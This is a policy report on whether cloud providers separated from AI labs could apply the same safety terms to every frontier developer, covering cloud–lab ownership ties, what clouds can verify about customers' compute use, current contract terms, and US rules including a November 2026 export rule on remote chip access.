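# Could cloud providers without their own AI labs enforce the same safety terms on every model developer?

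## Who owns the compute, and what separation would change

A compute provider, or cloud, gives others access to large-scale computing hardware for training or running AI models. Its biggest AI customers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Those developers cannot work without the hardware, so a cloud could require them to accept safety terms covering testing, safeguards, the customer's identity or the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). However, several of the largest clouds own part or all of a frontier developer, which raises the worry that they would favour it. One suggested remedy is to put clouds and frontier developers under different owners.

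### Why developers rent their hardware

Training a language model means passing a huge amount of text through it and adjusting its weights slightly at each step. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word. One chip would take far too long, so developers divide the calculation among many chips, which must exchange results quickly. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, explain in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that this requires specialised networking, buildings, cooling and a great deal of power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips and gives the upfront cost of building one as a main reason developers rent.

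Even developers that rent their compute spend heavily on it. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said a model then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the figure to reach $5 or $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure to train and run models in the first half of that year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

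A developer that rents compute gets remote access to servers and installs its own software on them, while the cloud provider looks after the machines and the building. Large customers reserve capacity years ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

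Renting compute is one part of a longer supply chain. An application such as ChatGPT sends its users' requests to a model, which runs in a data centre on specialised chips designed by Nvidia or by the cloud provider itself. Switching suppliers takes work because software written for one make of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's CUDA platform, for example, works only with Nvidia's chips. When the FTC staff wrote their report, developers could use the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only by renting them from the company that designed them.

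Those three companies operate at every level of the chain. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2025), they accounted for two thirds of worldwide cloud revenue at the end of 2024 and about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. Some developers avoid renting by relying on self-built compute, meaning data centres they own and use for their own models. Meta is the usual example.

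### How the clouds and the labs are tied together

An affiliated lab is a developer in which a cloud has a financial interest beyond payment for compute, through ownership, equity or a share of revenue. A cloud with an affiliated lab is an integrated cloud, and a cloud without one is an unaffiliated cloud, even if it depends on a single large customer.

The FTC study is the best baseline for these ties because FTC staff could demand unpublished company documents. They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using documents through September 2024. When the report came out in January 2025, publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. In return, the cloud providers got equity, certain rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and to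 exclusivity. The developers got discounted compute but had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The FTC added in its announcement of the study that all three cloud providers also build their own models, so they were competing with their partners from the start.

FTC staff found signs of unequal treatment, though they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Ramzanali cites a case from their report in which a cloud provider moved a startup further back in the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. This case is evidence about chip supply and does not show that a cloud provider has excused a partner from a safety condition.

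Since January 2025, cloud providers' investments in AI labs have grown and exclusivity has weakened. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI allowed OpenAI to operate only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The two companies loosened that arrangement in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*, a German report on Microsoft's quarterly figures.

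Cloud providers now also sell models they did not build. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing accounts; the cloud bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times reports that such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the clouds "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". On a strict reading, the resale fee is a share of revenue, so a cloud that held no Anthropic stock could still have an affiliated lab.

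The Anthropic shareholdings are the stakes Amazon and Google would hold after the planned share sale. They come from an amended filing of November 2026, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* summarises. Google also has an option on further shares, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) covers. The table shows the position in late 2026, except for the Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius rows, which are based mainly on Ramzanali's survey of September 2025.

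| Cloud | Developer | Form of the tie | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind | Full ownership since 2014 | Whole company; reported price over $500 million |
| Google | Anthropic | Non-voting shares, option to buy more, resale fee | 13.7%, per Asianet Newsable; option worth $10 billion, per EconoTimes |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Non-voting shares, convertible notes (loans exchangeable for shares), resale fee | 14.7%, or 23.8% if all the notes became shares, per Asianet Newsable |
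| Amazon | OpenAI | Equity | Minority stake |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Equity; share of revenue until 2030, with a cap; exclusivity looser since October 2025 | About 24%; over $13 billion invested; revenue share reportedly 20%, which neither company has confirmed, per appgefahren |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Investment, resale fee | $44.9 billion of compute on order, per Hindustan Times |
| SpaceX | xAI | Full ownership | Whole company |
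| Oracle | OpenAI | Co-investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture that serves only OpenAI, per Ramzanali | $500 billion project, per Ámbito |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Reversed: OpenAI holds shares in the cloud | Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, are customers too, per Ramzanali |
| Nebius | None directly | Nvidia holds shares in the cloud | Co-investor with Jeff Bezos's fund in a data supplier to Anthropic, per Ramzanali |

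Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX are integrated clouds by any definition. The last three rows are harder to classify. CoreWeave counts as unaffiliated because it has no stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI has a stake in CoreWeave. A tenant who is also a shareholder may have influence that other tenants lack. Oracle and OpenAI are partners in a venture with only one customer. Few large clouds have no connection, in either direction, to a frontier developer.

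How closely a cloud provider is tied to an AI lab also depends on whether one measures control or financial exposure. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can direct Anthropic through them. Both would still lose money if Anthropic's value fell. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, and the whole stake would equal roughly 5% of Amazon's own market value.

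Microsoft took in about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, but it has not published how much was rent for computers and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales. Leaked documents that Ámbito cites put the net revenue share at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Microsoft's income from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that most of the money was rent.

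### What separation would and would not cut

Structural separation is a legal ban on one company owning both an infrastructure business and the businesses that depend on it. Ramzanali describes it as a common tool of American regulation until the 1970s and says Congress used it to keep railroads from owning coal mines. In his proposal for the cloud, a company could own basic computing capacity and the tools for building on it, or the AI models, applications and other software that run on top, but not both. A parent company such as Amazon would sell its shares in its cloud business, and the two firms could not share staff or board members afterward.

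That is full divestiture, but people also use "separation" for weaker measures. A ban on equity stakes would let Google keep both its cloud and DeepMind but would stop cloud providers from holding shares in outside developers. An internal firewall would leave ownership unchanged but restrict what passes between the cloud's staff and the lab's. For example, the people who review a customer's safety record would not report to anyone who manages the company's own models.

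Of these measures, only divestiture would end the common ownership of Google's cloud and DeepMind, or of SpaceX's computing business and xAI. If Amazon sold its cloud, the cloud would lose its stake in Anthropic if Amazon kept the Anthropic shares, but not if the shares were sold with it.

An equity ban would force Amazon and Google to give up their combined 28.4% of Anthropic, and Microsoft to give up its roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI. Unless its drafters included them, the ban would not cover Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, the fees on sales of Claude, and perhaps Amazon's convertible notes. A firewall would leave every financial tie in place, so the company as a whole would still profit when its lab does well. It may still be worth having because it limits what the lab's managers can ask for or find out.

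Even under all of these measures, clouds would still collect rent from developers. On the rough figures above, rent is most of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI, so a fully separated cloud could still have strong reasons to keep one customer happy. The measures also wouldn't cover self-built compute. Ramzanali deliberately leaves it out of his proposal, partly because companies of every size still run their own machines and a law that covered them all would be hard to administer. A developer with enough money could therefore train in its own data centers without agreeing to any cloud's terms.

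### Where the idea comes from

The suggestion that cloud providers separated from AI labs might police developers even-handedly combines two proposals made for different reasons. Heim and colleagues proposed the policing, arguing that governments have trouble detecting violations of AI rules because they rely on what developers report about themselves. Cloud providers stand between governments and developers, and could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off access. Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks watch for illicit money on behalf of the state.

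Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the biggest cloud providers or in partnership with them, and warned that this brings "complex challenges for regulatory oversight". They proposed writing the rules to also cover compute a company supplies to itself, so that a developer could not escape them by labelling its own use as internal. They did not conclude that the companies should be broken up. If their approach works, separation is unnecessary for this purpose, but a firm would sometimes be checking its own compliance.

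Ramzanali proposed separating cloud providers from AI labs. His sample bill combines this separation with a neutrality rule, which forbids clouds to discriminate among similar customers with lawful and reasonable uses, and with know-your-customer checks, in which clouds verify customers' identities. He argues from competition and national security, and the conflicts of interest he documents mostly concern prices, scarce chips and copied products. Still, his proposals complement Heim's. A cloud that owns no lab has one less reason to be lenient with a lab, and a neutrality rule would legally require it to treat similar customers alike.

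Whether separation would work in practice depends on whether clouds with no affiliated lab could impose the same safety terms, with the same strictness, on every developer at a given scale. It also depends on whether integrated clouds relax such terms for the labs they own or fund. If integrated clouds do not favour their labs on safety, separation would be an expensive way to address a problem that does not exist. If they do, an unaffiliated cloud still might not be any stricter, since it has large customers to keep and competitors who might offer them an easier contract.

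## What a cloud can demand of a developer, and what it can check

A cloud can write almost any condition into a contract for compute. It could require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety policy or keep the weights on encrypted storage. But putting the same clause in every contract won't make the terms equally strict if the cloud can't find out whether developers comply, because careful developers will follow the clause and careless ones won't. How evenly a cloud could treat developers therefore depends partly on what it can check.

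### Four roles for a cloud

Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud act as a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer. As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft and sabotage. Keeping records of customers and their hardware use would take little extra work, because a cloud already holds most of the information for billing, fraud detection and maintenance. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to find out which company trained or ran a particular system. As a verifier, the cloud would look for discrepancies, for example by comparing a declared use with power and network data.

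A cloud can enforce its terms using others' findings as well as its own. For example, it can cut off a customer because a regulator has refused a licence or because the police have passed on intelligence. It could therefore apply terms that it has no means of checking itself, provided someone else discovers the breaches.

Cutting off a customer is technically easy. Clouds control their machines physically and through management software, and they routinely suspend accounts. They can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or holding back capacity until a permit arrives. They can't yet block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because they would have to inspect the customer's code or data to know which model was running. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the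 use of AI chips and rates access control by clouds as deployable now. Such control doesn't work if the customer owns the machines or can move to a provider in a less strict country.

A cloud and its customer share responsibility for security. The cloud handles locks, guards, cameras, firewalls, firmware updates and the separation of one customer's work from another's. The customer decides which of its staff can access the model weights and how to secure their accounts. According to Heim and colleagues, good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. A cloud can vouch for the security of its own buildings and network, but a thief who steals a developer's credentials may not need to break into either.

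### Establishing who the customer is

A full know-your-customer check covers a customer's identity, ultimate owners and intentions. Clouds already collect names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses from which people log in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that high-risk chip buyers also disclose their full ownership structure with percentages, the names of directors and large shareholders, the location of their facilities and the intended use of the chips. Compliance staff or an outside auditor would compare the names with sanctions and export-control lists, and software would search company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations. If these checks work, the seller learns which company is really placing the order.

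A determined customer can hide behind a shell company or submit false documents, which AI tools have made easier to produce. The screening software finds only the links that its database contains. Avellar and Grunewald consider the check well established but only moderately effective. They note that it takes place before a sale and can't monitor the customer afterward.

They are less confident in checking a customer's declared use against its line of business. A biology laboratory that suddenly rented an enormous amount of compute would attract attention, but a front company could choose a line of business that explains the demand.

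These weaknesses matter more when the customer is a smuggler than when it is a frontier developer. Few customers need frontier-scale capacity, so a cloud provider can investigate each one as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. The best-known labs, such as Anthropic, don't hide their existence, so the harder task is finding out what they do with the machines.

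### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from hardware, power and network data whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. The simplest version uses only the customer's order. A customer who reserves tens of thousands of AI chips, connected by a very fast network, for several months is probably planning a large training run.

More precise versions measure how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep its chips working at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between them and exchange little data with the internet. A system answering users' requests has to exchange data with the internet continually. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial clouds told the researchers that they often collected such measurements already, to understand and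 improve their services. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they control all the software, but the cloud can still measure electricity use and network traffic from outside the server.

Heim and colleagues set out how a cloud could turn these measurements into a routine check:

1. The cloud lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed.
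2. It gathers labelled examples of training and other work on each configuration, either by running the jobs itself or by simulating them.
3. It sets thresholds that separate the categories, or trains a machine-learning classifier to do so.
4. It identifies each customer using that hardware, asks what the customer is doing, compares the answer with the classifier's output and investigates where the two conflict or the classifier is unsure.

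The best-known evidence that classifiers can do this comes from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures (basic designs) with 95% accuracy. Studies of other high-performance computing work reached similar accuracy, some using only measurements of power draw.

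Heim and colleagues give several reasons those results may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly generated the labelled examples by running jobs themselves, probably with more standardised software and data than real customers would use. They also tested few hardware configurations and scales. Finally, a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If 10 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs and the classifier were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would catch nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Looking only at customers with enough chips for frontier training would shorten the list considerably, but staff would still have to follow up on the flagged jobs.

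A customer can also try to disguise its work by using unusual number formats, generating misleading traffic to outside networks or deliberately underusing chips and memory. All of these waste capacity, and on a run costing tens of millions of dollars or more, the waste may cost more than complying would. Classifiers can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them, because new chips and training methods change the patterns they are built to detect.

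Two years later, the evidence had not improved much. Ansari rates classification as deployable for cooperative customers but only "near-term" for customers who try to evade it, because nobody has systematically tested it on deliberately disguised work. The rating relies on the same 95% result from Heim and colleagues, so it adds no independent test. Ansari also found no published study of how often a classifier using only power measurements would mislabel other work as AI training.

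Even a perfect classifier would tell a cloud provider only that a customer was training a large model, not whether the model was dangerous or the developer was careful. The provider could still use that fact to trigger a safety term, by asking for an evaluation report once a training run passes a certain size.

### Counting the computation

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used, where an operation is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The calculation is:

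**operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the average share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It is well below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A cloud that can't measure utilisation can assume a typical value and get the other figures it needs from its billing records. With more access, it can improve the estimate using counters built into the chips, the flow of data through their memory or the power they draw.

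A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, would need about 38,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This estimate uses a common figure for the H100 of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 34% utilisation, each chip would contribute about 2.64 × 10^21 operations over the 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

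Heim and colleagues use the same threshold, period and utilisation but estimate around 60,000 H100s. They don't give the peak speed they assumed; their total implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, well below the common figure. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

| Assumed peak per chip (operations per second) | Utilisation | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
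|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^14 | 34% | about 60,000 |
| 10^15 | 34% | about 38,000 |
| 10^15 | 50% | about 26,000 |
| 10^15 | 100% | about 13,000 |

The difference would matter in a contract, because a cloud that questioned only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000, who at the higher peak speed would pass 10^26 operations in about 85 days. The last row is useful for ruling customers out, since none can exceed 100% utilisation. Anyone with fewer than about 13,000 of these chips could not have reached the threshold in 90 days using 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers the chips run about twice as fast and the limit falls by half, so a term based on compute would have to specify the number format as well as the total.

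A customer's total compute use puts an upper limit on the size of its largest possible training run. The same total might represent one very large model, dozens of small ones or a service with millions of users, and the provider needs workload classification to tell how much went to each.

Customers can hardly falsify billing records, but they can split a training run across several accounts or clouds. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it has computed so far. A company that uses an enormous cluster for two weeks may be doing one part of a longer run, even though its total at that cloud stays under the threshold. To spot the other parts, competing clouds would have to share information.

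Avellar and Grunewald propose a "compute provisioning audit" based on this calculation. The cloud gathers its allocation logs and bills, calculates the operations for each customer, checks the total against the chip-hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year to an accredited auditor or to the US agency that enforces export controls. They call the idea novel and rate its likely effectiveness as medium, based on their own judgment rather than a trial. They designed the audit to enforce possible limits on sales of compute to foreign customers, but a cloud could use the same procedure to decide which developers fall under a safety term. However, the cloud would supply both the logs and the calculation, so an auditor who read only the report would have to trust the cloud.

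Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, a companion review about models in use, that developers can stay below a training threshold and add ability afterwards, by fine-tuning the model or letting it compute for longer on each question. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given much more computing time per answer might match one trained with 10^26, a gain that an account of training alone would miss.

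### Watching models in use

How much a cloud provider can see of a running model depends on what it sells. If it rents chips to a developer that runs its own model on them, the provider sees that the machines are busy and that there is network traffic. If it sells access to the model through its own service, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, it handles every request. It can count the units of text going in and out, link them to an account and limit how many requests that account may send.

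Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found commercial technology for 15 of them, including request counting, account tracing and limits on use. This is encouraging for clouds that sell models, but the evidence comes from documentation for the hosted models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it doesn't show that a cloud could do the same for a developer who only rents its chips.

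Two methods closer to that situation are less advanced. The first applies to models that send each request through only a few of their internal parts, because the choice of parts could reveal what kind of work the model is doing. Ansari rates this method near-term because the information exists inside the system, but none of the companies offers that information to customers. The second method, measuring the electricity used by individual requests, is still speculative.

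Ansari assigned the ratings. A second person independently checked seven of the 20 methods, agreed with Ansari on five and gave the other two more cautious ratings. A "deployable" rating means the underlying technology is in commercial use, not that it would withstand a dishonest operator. Ansari found none of the methods adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator running the model.

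A company that hosts other developers' models can still monitor them closely. Ansari reports that Google's Vertex AI service has a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring and a separate 60-day tier for designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Google holds shares in Anthropic and still applies special monitoring to its models. This monitoring covers how customers use the models, not whether Anthropic followed safety rules when it built them.

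In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider looking for suspicious patterns of computation among developers who rent chips to run their own models. A sudden surge, for instance, might indicate that someone is preparing an attack, because searching software for security flaws can benefit from a lot of computing time. They doubt that such surges would stand out reliably from ordinary heavy use. They see more promise in combining signals, so that staff would examine selected logs only if a surge coincided with a warning from an automatic content filter and the customer's known business didn't explain it.

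Reading content on rented chips would probably require new privacy technology, and monitoring at the necessary scale might be neither lawful nor affordable. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the feasibility of governance through clouds "has yet to be investigated in depth". Nine of the eleven authors work for Google DeepMind, the AI lab of a cloud provider. They may know the practical obstacles well, but their employer would also be subject to any new monitoring duties.

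### Which terms a cloud could check

The possible safety terms fall into three groups, according to whose knowledge the cloud would have to rely on.

| Term | What the cloud could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The cloud can check it itself** | | |
| Customer's identity and owners | Identity documents, payments, company records | Shell companies and false documents |
| Scale of compute | Bills, chip allocations, power use | Runs spread over several accounts or clouds |
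| Physical security of the data centre | Its own buildings and equipment | Doesn't cover the developer's staff or offices |
| **The cloud needs someone else's document** | | |
| Outside safety evaluation | The evaluator's report | The tested model may differ from the one in use |
| Audit of the developer's security | The auditor's certificate | Practices may change after the audit |
| Published safety framework | The published text | A developer can publish a policy and ignore it |
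| **The cloud can't now check it** | | |
| Which data the developer used in training | Nothing without access to data or code | Depends on the developer's word |
| Which tests the developer ran internally | Nothing without access to data or code | Depends on the developer's word |
| Whether the safeguards work | Nothing conclusive | Someone has to try to break them |

Most conditions that people would recognise as AI safety terms are in the lower two groups. A cloud can check on its own who the customer is, roughly how much compute it used, and whether the building is well guarded, but it needs help to check almost anything about the model itself.

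A cloud can easily check a term that requires a document. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud could refuse capacity for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. The cloud's staff wouldn't have to understand the model, only to confirm that the document is genuine, current and about the right system. Such a rule is also easy to apply uniformly, because every developer either has the document or doesn't. A term requiring "adequate" testing would be harder to apply uniformly, since someone at the cloud would have to decide what was adequate and could be more generous to one customer than to another.

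The quality of the check then depends on whoever issued the document. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists reports of capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) as already available, but notes that they describe a test and its result without independently proving either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four levels of assurance in AI auditing. At the highest level, auditors would make short-notice visits, examine the hardware and monitor continuously for active deception. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such audits aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

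Inspections can also fail because someone stages them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list might have missed the substitution, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment actually runs. Similarly, a safety evaluation would need to confirm that the evaluator had access to the real model.

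Heim and colleagues reject the idea that clouds should read a developer's code and data to check terms they can't check now. Clouds promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the machines working or to obey the law, and the code is among a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer would have particular reason to refuse if the cloud also owned a competing lab. Even full access wouldn't settle whether a safeguard works, because a filter may look sensible in the code and still fail against a skilled attacker.

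### What confidential computing could add, and what it hides

Confidential computing might let a developer prove some facts about its work without disclosing its files. This hardware protection hides a customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. As Ansari describes Nvidia's H100, the protection starts with secret keys that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture. At startup, the chip accepts only software with a valid signature. It then runs the customer's work in an isolated area that the cloud's own software can't read, and produces a signed report on what it is running. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can check the report's signature and learn only the reported facts.

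Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might prove in this way, for example, that it ran a particular evaluation, that the model got a particular score, or that training did or did not use a certain dataset. A developer might also prove that total compute stayed below a limit. If the method worked at full scale, the cloud could check several terms for which it would otherwise have to take the developer's word. A signed score would still be only as informative as the test behind it, and the verifier would need to confirm that the model tested was the one later in use.

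Once switched on, the same protection prevents the cloud from reading prompts, outputs, weights or training code, even if it suspects misuse. The cloud would still know how many chips the customer had and for how long, and roughly how much power they drew. Heim and colleagues see the secrecy partly as an advantage, since a government can't force a cloud to hand over what it can't read. A cloud that wants to enforce safety terms would have to write into the contract which facts the customer must prove before it agreed to the protection.

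Ansari judges that the technology still needs research and development before it can be used to verify AI training, mainly because the implementations described in the review don't protect work spread over many AI chips, and frontier training uses thousands. That limitation comes from an earlier paper, and Nvidia had said it would add support for this in a later generation, so newer chips may already have reduced the problem. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's older version of the technology, and attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing.

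The prospects for checking are better once a model is in use. *Beyond Training* classes proof that a given model produced a given answer as near-term, or roughly two or three years away. The hardware is already on the market, and according to Ansari, the obstacle is that companies haven't built it into the model services they sell. Of the four companies in the study, only Google had even part of the necessary product, and its main model service didn't offer it.

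Confidential computing could also reduce how much anyone has to trust the cloud provider, because a regulator could check the chip's signature directly. This works best if the chip's manufacturer has no stake in the result. If the chip is Google's or Amazon's own, its signature could depend on keys controlled by the company that owns the cloud and has a financial interest in the lab.

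## What contracts and law require of clouds now

Cloud providers could already ask a developer for an evaluation report or a security audit before renting it thousands of chips, but the large providers' standard terms don't require either. Those terms forbid illegal and harmful uses, and a new American rule adds a check on the customer's country. Other laws require model testing and protection of weights, but they place those duties on developers.

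### Published and private contracts

Clouds publish acceptable-use policies that list what customers may not do on their machines. AWS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans illegal and fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, the promotion of violence or terrorism, and the sexual exploitation of children. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025, since replaced) begins by banning violations of legal rights. Microsoft's and Oracle's standard terms follow the same pattern. The *Acceptable Use* terms of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud that specialises in AI chips, require customers to obey the law, keep only lawful data on the servers and take sole responsibility for that data.

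A developer could train a very capable model, skip every safety test and leave the weights on a poorly secured server without breaking any of these bans. Amazon's and CoreWeave's policies date from 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) gives the cloud more discretion. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, the policy takes effect when a customer creates an account. It holds customers responsible for anyone who uses their accounts, with or without permission, and lets CoreWeave act against any use it judges to fall within the policy's scope, even one the policy doesn't describe. CoreWeave could perhaps use this discretion against a reckless developer. But the policy sets no standard for recklessness, so the company could also treat a large customer more leniently than a small one.

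Amazon could easily impose a safety term on all its ordinary cloud customers by changing its standard terms. AWS can revise its policy by posting a new version, which customers accept by using the service.

Unlike ordinary customers, frontier developers negotiate their own contracts. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file their most important contracts with the securities regulator, though they may black out sensitive passages. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI became public this way. It covers bare-metal servers and defines the acceptable-use policy as the one "in the form attached as Exhibit B". Read literally, those words fix the policy's text at signing, so CoreWeave couldn't add a safety term for OpenAI by updating its website unless another clause allows it.

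Another contract CoreWeave filed, with Meta, has exhibits on security standards, data protection and acceptable use. Security standards in such contracts usually describe how the supplier must protect the customer's data. They would help keep a model's weights safe inside the cloud provider's data centers but wouldn't require the developer to protect them elsewhere.

Most contracts between clouds and large labs remain secret. Some may contain safety conditions, and companies occasionally announce such a condition, as SpaceX did for Anthropic. So outsiders can't compare the terms a cloud sets for its affiliated lab with those it sets for that lab's rivals.

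### Earlier attempts to make clouds check customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American clouds, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of foreign customers. The department was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers. A cloud would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and IP addresses, and who ultimately owned or controlled the account. To find out which customers were foreign, it would have had to ask American customers some questions too.

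The proposal also contained a duty specific to AI. A cloud would have had to report to the department when it knew that its dealings with a foreign customer could result in a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. This was closer to a safety measure because it depended on what the model might be able to do. However, the cloud would only have had to inform the government, and would not have had to require any tests from the developer.

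Cloud companies objected to the burden, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that the AI reporting duty was based on. The identification duty was based on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

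- obtain the customer's identity and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records, including the IP addresses used for access, for seven years;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied to both domestic and foreign customers. They would have given every large cloud the same basic information about its customers and the same means of stopping them. The developer was still responsible for the safety tests, and the operator didn't have to confirm that the developer had done them.

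The thresholds also left a gap. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, but its cluster duties applied only to clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second for each H100, reaching that capacity would take 100,000 chips, or about 50,000 using the faster 8-bit arithmetic. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 38,000 H100s, so a cloud with that many could have hosted the training of a covered model without being subject to the cluster duties.

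Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone would use them in risky settings. The narrower frontier AI law that California passed a year later left out the duties on cluster operators.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The rule that did take effect came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the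 provider sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Under BIS conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, companies could export certain chips to China only if the recipient used "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule that also applies to data centres in other countries, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments.

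#### The threshold

A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are destined for a data centre that gives companies from certain countries too much computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group.

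National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit in chips is then:

**989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips**

A data centre therefore passes the limit when it provides 758 H100s. With Nvidia's newer B200, it takes 334 chips, or five of the 72-chip racks Nvidia sells.

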